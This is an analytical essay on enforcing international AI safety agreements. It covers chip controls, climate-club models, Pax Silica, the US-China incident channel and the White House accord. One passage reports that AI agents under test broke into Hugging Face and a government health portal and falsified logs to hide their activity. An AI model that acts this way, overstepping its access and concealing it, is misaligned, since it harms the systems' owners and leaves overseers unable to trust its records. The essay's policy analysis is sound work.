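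Every UN member eventually ratified the protocol, partly because the trade restrictions assured members that their factories wouldn't lose business to factories in countries that hadn't joined. It also helped that companies developed substitutes at a reasonable cost. Members considered banning goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as electronics cleaned with them, and decided that this was impractical. Customs officers can't tell how a circuit board was cleaned. Trade restrictions on AI would face a similar problem, because customers can't tell from a chatbot's answers whether its developer broke a cap on training.

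The Financial Action Task Force, a group of governments, sets standards against money laundering without a treaty. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere then check those countries' transactions more closely or refuse their business. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* (Hoffman, Caleo and colleagues, 2015) describes the task force's recommendations as non-binding but powerfully coercive, because countries raise their standards to keep dealing with foreign banks. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), a paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that being put on the milder "grey list" cut a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

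AI chipmakers and cloud companies could take on the role of the banks. Under the November rule, data centres are already expected to find out who owns their customers, and a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. But the lists mainly show that governments will pass laws and set up agencies under pressure. It is far less certain that this has reduced money laundering by much, because nobody can measure money laundering well.

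The global minimum tax, which more than 130 countries and territories agreed to in 2021, instead removes what a company would gain from laxer rules. Large multinationals are supposed to pay at least 15% on their profits in each country. Suppose a company reports €100 million of profit in a haven that taxes it at 5%. The haven collects €5 million, and the parent company's home country can collect the €10 million needed to reach 15%. If the home country doesn't, other countries where the group operates may do so. The company saves nothing by using the haven, so the haven has little reason not to charge 15% itself.

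But the tax has exceptions. Companies can exclude some profit linked to real staff and buildings. In January 2026, after American politicians threatened retaliatory taxes, the participating governments also agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from both rules that let other countries collect the shortfall. Those groups still owe any top-up tax that the haven itself charges. The United States could demand a similar exemption from an AI agreement, since it is home to most of the leading developers. If it won one, other governments would have little reason to hold their own companies back.

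### A club that charges for staying out

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus worked out how large a penalty such a regime needs. To stop countries from leaving others to cut carbon emissions, members of his proposed club set a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members.

Nordhaus modelled 15 regions, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no club lasted. Each region did only what was worthwhile for itself, and the average carbon price was roughly a tenth of what would have been best for the world. Tariffs of a few percent could hold a large club together at a price of $25. As with arms agreements, a deeper commitment needed a larger penalty. The club could come close to the ideal at prices up to about $50, but at $100 even a 10% tariff couldn't sustain full membership.

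Punishing others usually hurts the punisher, but in the model a modest tariff benefits the countries that charge it, so they have no reason to withdraw the threat. This assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, and Nordhaus wanted to change trade law to forbid retaliation. Refusing to sell chips, by contrast, loses the seller money and may provoke retaliation, such as China's earlier controls on rare earths.

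But unlike a tariff, denying a country chips also prevents the forbidden work. Suppose a small country can earn 3 by hosting training that a club forbids, and that joining the club would cost it 1 for inspections.

| What the club does to outsiders | Country joins | Country stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 3 |
| Charges a tariff that costs the country 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Denies chips, so the country loses its hosting income and 2 more from ordinary AI services | −1 | −2 |
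| Denies chips, but another supplier replaces half of them | −1 | 0.5 |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, joining the agreement is worthwhile for the country only if staying out would cut it off from chips completely. If a second supplier sells it chips, it keeps half of its hosting income and loses only 1 on ordinary services, so it stays out.

### Who would have to join?

An AI club would therefore need the countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines more than it would need many members. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan could deny advanced chips to almost anyone today. China is the main alternative supplier, but a small one so far. Epoch AI expects the chips Huawei makes in 2026 to have less than 4% of the computing power of those Nvidia ships, according to ServerNews. A club without China could close most havens for now, although its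 power would shrink as Chinese production grew. It also couldn't limit what China does at home.

If China were a member, hardly anyone outside the club could supply chips to a haven. The club would still need help from countries such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, because chips already installed there would keep working. In return for inspections, it could offer them cloud services and a reliable supply of chips, which is probably the strongest inducement available. It could also deny outsiders repairs, software updates and the best American models. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) recommends common international standards for cloud providers, so that developers can't simply move their work to a less demanding one, but says more study is needed on how to get broad support for them.

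### Could Pax Silica do the job?

Pax Silica is an American-led group of countries that cooperate on the AI supply chain. It began in December 2025, and by June 2026 it included Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the EU, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The group includes many of the countries an AI club would need, though Taiwan and Malaysia are not on The National's list.

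On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine other members signed the San Francisco Declaration. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) gives the full text. The signatories agree on which technologies and infrastructure they want to protect, from chips to ports, and plan five working groups. They promise to cooperate in enforcing their own policies against "undue access, influence, or control". But the declaration does not limit what members may build, require safety tests or impose penalties.

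Its purpose is also different. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes the group as a coalition to compete with China. Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs it, said in June that governments shouldn't approach AI mainly "through the lens of restriction". When the declaration appeared, China's foreign ministry said it opposed closed and exclusive groupings (VOA, 2026).

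Membership doesn't seem to bring much protection either. Singapore signed the declaration on the 15th, and the chip rule issued at almost the same time made it one of the five countries whose chip imports need a licence. Countries join Nordhaus's club to escape the tariff, but a government that sees how Singapore was treated has less reason to think that joining Pax Silica will secure its supply.

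Pax Silica now mainly serves the rivalry with China, but its members could use the same ownership checks and shipping records to enforce a safety agreement. They would first have to accept a common limit on their own developers, including American ones, and offer chips to any country that accepted the same limit and inspections. The Montreal Protocol made a similar offer to non-members that met its limits. China could gain from such an offer, since under current American policy no safety commitment would get it the best chips.

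### Why published weights escape

A ban on trade with outsiders works when goods have to cross a border, and chip controls work when a project needs many chips. But downloadable weights cross borders as ordinary data, and running a model takes far less hardware than training it. DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model, has 1.6 trillion published weights, according to The Wire China's *Surrounding American AI from the South* (2026). At one byte each, they would fit in the memory of 20 H100s, far below the November rule's threshold of about 750, and storing them less precisely could halve the number needed.

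Market rules don't help much either. The EU can fine a company that sells a forbidden model to Europeans, but it would struggle to find everyone who has downloaded a copy. Users can also modify their copies, for example to remove safeguards. The Wire China reports that American models' share of downloads from sites such as Hugging Face has fallen from 60% to 16% in four years, largely because Chinese models are cheap. The United States used to control exports of model weights, but the control never covered published weights, and the November rule abolished it.

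An agreement would therefore have to stop developers from publishing dangerous models. The countries that supply chips could require anyone using them to test models before release, and cloud companies could put the same requirement in their contracts. These requirements would cover a developer in Malaysia that depends on imported or rented chips, but not a Chinese laboratory that trains at home on chips it already owns. The Chinese government would have to impose the requirement itself, and would lose some influence abroad by doing so, because it promotes open models to win over developing countries.

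## Are agreements without enforcement worth having?

Governments have made several agreements about AI safety, and none of them sets a penalty for breaking it. The table compares four of them with a domestic accord between the White House and six American companies.

| Instrument | What it obliges | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | Governments must keep public bodies' use of AI consistent with human rights, and deal with risks from companies | National oversight bodies; a conference of the parties | Discussion |
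| US-China dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | The two sides will exchange views and set up a channel | Nobody | Nothing specified |
| US-China understanding on military AI (November 2026) | A human takes part in major military decisions | Nobody | Nothing specified |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September 2026) | Nothing; it makes proposals | Nobody | Nothing to breach |
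| White House accord (2026) | Companies "should" adopt controls and audits | Company boards, and auditors the companies hire | Nothing specified |

An agreement without penalties can work well if it covers things that both sides want anyway. For example, countries keep to the agreed radio frequency for ships in distress because a country that chose another would only endanger its own sailors.

### What the promises amount to

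The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its convention, the only treaty in the table, for signature in September 2024. It takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council members, and it binds only those that ratify. Even for them it does little about a race, because it doesn't cover national defence, lets governments exempt work that protects national security, and mostly leaves out research on systems that nobody has released. The United States signed it under President Biden, but a signature alone doesn't oblige a state to carry out a treaty, and China took no part in the negotiations.

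*China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the US-China AI arrangement as one of eight items. The two governments will "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and establish a channel for AI incidents. They haven't said publicly what counts as an incident or what each must tell the other.

The channel doesn't seem to be working yet. On 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November. By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was open.

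The November understanding on military AI is known mainly from a television interview in which Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's account of the meeting mentioned keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The article also raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. The two countries did better in 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise was narrower, but both governments put it in writing, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not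 AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

A government can also keep a promise of human involvement and still make the mistakes the promise was meant to prevent. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) relays a CNN report that a chatbot used by American military intelligence in the spring of 2026 wrongly reported that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the chatbot's report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment. If the account is right, humans were involved throughout, so boarding the ship because of the error would still have complied with the November understanding.

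After the same trip, Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. Trump has mostly opposed regulation, so the announcement is a change of tone, but it does not yet give either country any terms to comply with.

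Other governments have made more specific proposals. In September, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" during the UN General Assembly. According to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), they want companies to publish safety protocols, with mandatory tests and outside review, and want governments to report serious incidents to each other. They also want the UN to consider a body that could verify compliance and call states together when AI crosses a dangerous threshold. The United States, China, Britain, India, Japan and South Korea didn't sign.

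The signatories can't slow the two leaders, the United States and China, by themselves, but they could do part of what they propose without them. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which both signed and host foreign AI companies, could require any developer that uses their data centres to report incidents. Germany, Canada and Australia could require the same of any developer that sells there. If the signatories don't adopt such rules at home, it will be hard to believe that the absence of the two leaders is holding them back.

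Britain hopes to do something similar through the G20. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a "pact" on common AI standards at the group's summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises reporting by Politico. He would need American and Chinese approval, and few people know what form the pact would take.

### An accord that nobody could break

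The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the one-page White House accord with Trump, who called it "morally binding". *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published in Homeland Security News Wire, is by a former official of CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. The law requires any conditions CFIUS places on an investment to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The accord's main sentence is "we believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits. The former official says a government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" at once, because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. The companies use "will" only when they commit to meeting regularly to set standards.

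On 3 December the White House and the companies added deadlines, according to CNA (2026). By the end of 2026 each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce by then how it will keep its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls and "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

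The dates are an improvement because anyone can ask on 1 January whether Meta has hired an auditor, and the answer will be yes or no. The promise about board committees is weaker, since a company that misses the date can say it only aimed to meet it. The companies also choose their own auditors, and the White House announced no penalty for missing a deadline.

But the government that made the accord can pass laws and issue orders, and it has already used export controls to take Anthropic's newest models off the market for weeks. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) describes the administration's handling of new models as effectively a secret licensing system. A company that ignored the accord would have to consider how the administration might respond. The same wording in an agreement between Washington and Beijing would be much weaker,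 because neither government has authority over the other.

### What an incident channel could do

The strongest case for the US-China arrangement is that it could stop an accident from turning into a conflict. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after messages in the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. In 1967, during the Six-Day War, Washington used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft flying towards the fighting were going to help a damaged American ship. The hotline had no enforcement and didn't need any, because neither government wanted a war over a misunderstanding.

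AI agents can cause incidents that one government mistakes for an attack by another. VOA reports that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If engineers at a Chinese ministry or power company found an American agent inside their network, their government might reasonably think that Washington had sent it. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) warns that rivals who already distrust each other could easily take such an incident for deliberate escalation.

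A phone line is easier to set up than the reporting it would depend on. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its large AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. They would probably also need technical staff. The Hugging Face break-in shows why company reports matter. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Washington would have had no information to pass on during those days.

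Experts also disagree about what should trigger a call. Triolo suggests unauthorised access by an AI agent to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the attack on Hugging Face had crossed a border, it would clearly have met Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's. Huxiu reports that the governments haven't settled who decides what counts as a serious threat, and that China doesn't want the United States to define it alone.

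Even a prompt call might not convince the other side, because a government that had launched a deliberate attack could also call and claim it was an accident. The other side would want evidence, which an honest government might have trouble supplying if its agents had falsified logs to try to hide their activity, as the agents in the Hugging Face case did. Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren would address part of this problem by having the two countries review each incident together afterwards. Over several incidents, each side could learn how reliable the other's explanations were.

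A call might also go unanswered. After an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, American officials struggled to reach anyone in Beijing. In 2023 China's defence minister refused a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Beijing has sometimes refused to talk in order to show displeasure, which makes a channel least reliable when relations are worst. The two militaries have now agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The memorandum could matter more than the AI channel in a case like the cargo ship, where China would have faced a boarding party because of the error.

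A channel for reporting accidents requires so little of governments that it is worth having even if it works only some of the time. But it does nothing about the AI race, because a government can report every accident promptly and still train the most dangerous model it can build.

### Tools now, limits later

Some people want weak agreements because they could lead to stronger ones. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* took this view. More than 1,200 had signed by the day after it appeared, including Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support joint work with other countries on the tools and rules needed to "pace", or deliberately slow, automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research themselves. They didn't ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to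 many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but do want to be able to slow down later.

An agreement to develop inspection tools is easier to reach than a limit, because someone who thinks the danger is small can still accept that the tools would be useful. It also leaves the hardest decision for later, since a government that has paid for inspection equipment hasn't promised to let anyone use it.

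The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes that governments specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to be dangerous and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as making models safer or putting existing ones to use. IFP thinks that people who disagree about the danger could accept this, because those who expect no dangerous speed-up would expect the limits never to apply. Like any limit on capabilities, the proposal would depend on reliable tests.

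IFP also wants the US government's AI testing centre and industry to form a consortium. It would build prototype verification equipment, lend out hardware for testing it, and coordinate the construction of one data centre whose activities outsiders could fully verify. American officials would use the dialogue with China to write guidelines for handling rapid gains in capability and to prepare verification measures. Much of this work would be useful even without a treaty, since a company could use the same equipment to prove its claims to customers or regulators at home.

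In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose four functions for the dialogue, which the governments would introduce in phases: developing shared definitions, exchanging information routinely, setting up procedures for notifying each other, and reviewing incidents afterwards. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have met since 1998 to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They conclude that such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful. Even so, China cancelled the military talks in 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024.

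The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, listed five goals for the two governments to work towards in September: an "AI red phone", a definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down, a working group on pacing, a declaration that research on controlling AI should be public, and a joint statement by the presidents about loss of control. The governments promised a phone and set a date for further talks. They announced no definition, and neither government's summary mentions pacing.

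Sharing safety research deserves more attention than it has had, because it needs no enforcement. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States might want to publish its methods for controlling AI even if China published nothing, since Americans would also be safer if Chinese developers used them. A method that makes a model more obedient may also make it more useful to an army, but when a safety method has little other value, a country loses little by sharing it first.

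### Do frameworks harden?

The best precedent for a useful agreement without enforcement is the ozone convention that governments signed in Vienna in March 1985. It set no limits on any chemical. Two months later British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica, and in 1987 the Montreal Protocol set limits and restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined. The convention didn't persuade governments to accept limits, but because of it they had already agreed to negotiate and knew who would take part.

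The climate convention of 1992 had a similar design, but what followed was much less impressive. Cutting carbon emissions cost far more than replacing a few chemicals, and meetings didn't change that. A framework seems to save time once governments want a strong agreement, but to do little to make them want one. Saving time matters a lot in AI. If algorithmic efficiency grew sixfold a year, the computing needed to match a given model would fall by a factor of nearly 90 in two and a half years, the time between Vienna and Montreal.

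A framework also has to last until governments need it. American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but that channel didn't outlast the Biden administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks. Whatever officials learned in Geneva about each other's concerns was out of date by the time talks resumed.

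The new dialogue is part of US-China economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That may help it last, because both governments have strong commercial reasons to keep those consultations going. The arrangement also puts AI safety on the same agenda as tariffs and farm purchases, so either side could hold up progress on one to get its way on another.

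### How a weak agreement could do harm

The most serious objection is false assurance. An agreement that makes people feel safer without making them safer may lead them to drop precautions they still need. In the stag hunt where mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state, racing alone 2, a mutual race −50 and being left behind −100, the state should hold back only if it is at least 86% sure that its rival will too. If a cordial summit convinces the state that the chance is 90% but leaves the true chance at 50%, the state will hold back and get −45 on average, when racing would have averaged −24.

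Neither government currently seems likely to trust the other too much. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on rented chips three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said the next day that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. None of the US-China agreements requires either government to hold back, so neither can be exploited for complying with them.

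The military understanding is more worrying, because a vague promise of human control could make an accident look like an attack. If a software fault caused a Chinese drone to fire on an American ship, American officers who believed that a human always approves such actions would be more likely to think it was deliberate. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that unless governments define which decisions must stay with humans, commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on the machine's recommendations. A person would still approve each strike, but perhaps without time to question it.

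False assurance may also affect people outside the talks. A legislator who hears that companies have signed a safety accord may see less need for a law, and voters may think that two presidents who promise guardrails have the problem under control. This effect is hard to measure, and an agreement could instead make a law easier to pass, since a company that has publicly endorsed outside audits will find it awkward to lobby against a law requiring them. The outcome probably depends on whether journalists and opponents keep asking what happened to the promises.

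Weak agreements may also take up effort that could have gone into better ones, but that objection holds only if better ones were available. Chris McGuire, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA. A Tsinghua scholar quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina likewise calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommends focusing on narrow areas where both countries clearly share the risk. If they are right, the officials in the dialogue aren't giving up a treaty they could otherwise have had. They would still do better to spend the time testing inspection equipment than drafting general principles.

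A third worry is that governments will use dialogue as cover for racing. So far they have done little to hide the race. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Dialogue would become more useful as cover if pressure for a real limit grew, because both governments could then say that talks were already under way. Countries outside the talks also complain that a dialogue about stability between two powers could turn into an effort to set rules for everyone else, as the Tribune warns.

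### What would show that an agreement is getting stronger

Four developments would be better evidence than more meetings and warmer statements, which wouldn't show much because both governments can produce them without changing anything. Each development would require more of the governments than the one before.

The easiest measure to adopt is a written threshold for what governments must report through the incident channel. A useful threshold would list the kinds of event that count, set a deadline and leave little to the sender's judgement. For example, each government might have to notify the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI agent from its territory had broken into a network in the other country. The channel would add little if it carried only news that was already public, so it would be a good sign if a government used it to report something embarrassing that its rival hadn't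 noticed.

The next step would be laws that make developers report incidents to their own government, because without them governments would have little to share through the channel. IFP wants Congress to require such reports and protect whistleblowers. American states have started legislating on audits, and the Center for American Progress notes that an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. Disclosure may not change behaviour by itself, since Hoffman and colleagues detected no effect from transparency requirements in treaties outside trade and finance. It would still be useful here because another government could act on the information.

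Joint tests of verification would be a bigger step, because each side would learn something about what the other could detect. Chinese and Western researchers have already worked together on verification proposals for the Safe AI Forum, but a test that officials took part in would mean more. The test should include a team that tries to cheat. For example, engineers from both countries could set up a small cluster of chips, and one group could try to hide a training run in ordinary work while the other looked for it. If the hidden run went unnoticed, negotiators would learn not to rely on that method without either country losing a secret.

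An agreed response to a breach would be the sign that requires governments to give up the most. The first version could be a promise that a developer will switch off any system that breaks into a foreign network and keep it off until both governments have seen an explanation. A later version could require both countries to stop a certain kind of AI research once it passed a threshold. In September Bessent ruled out a pause because "the Chinese won't pause", which leaves open what the United States would do if China agreed to one and let inspectors check. Neither government has yet said what it would give up in return for the other's restraint, and an agreed response would require both to do so.
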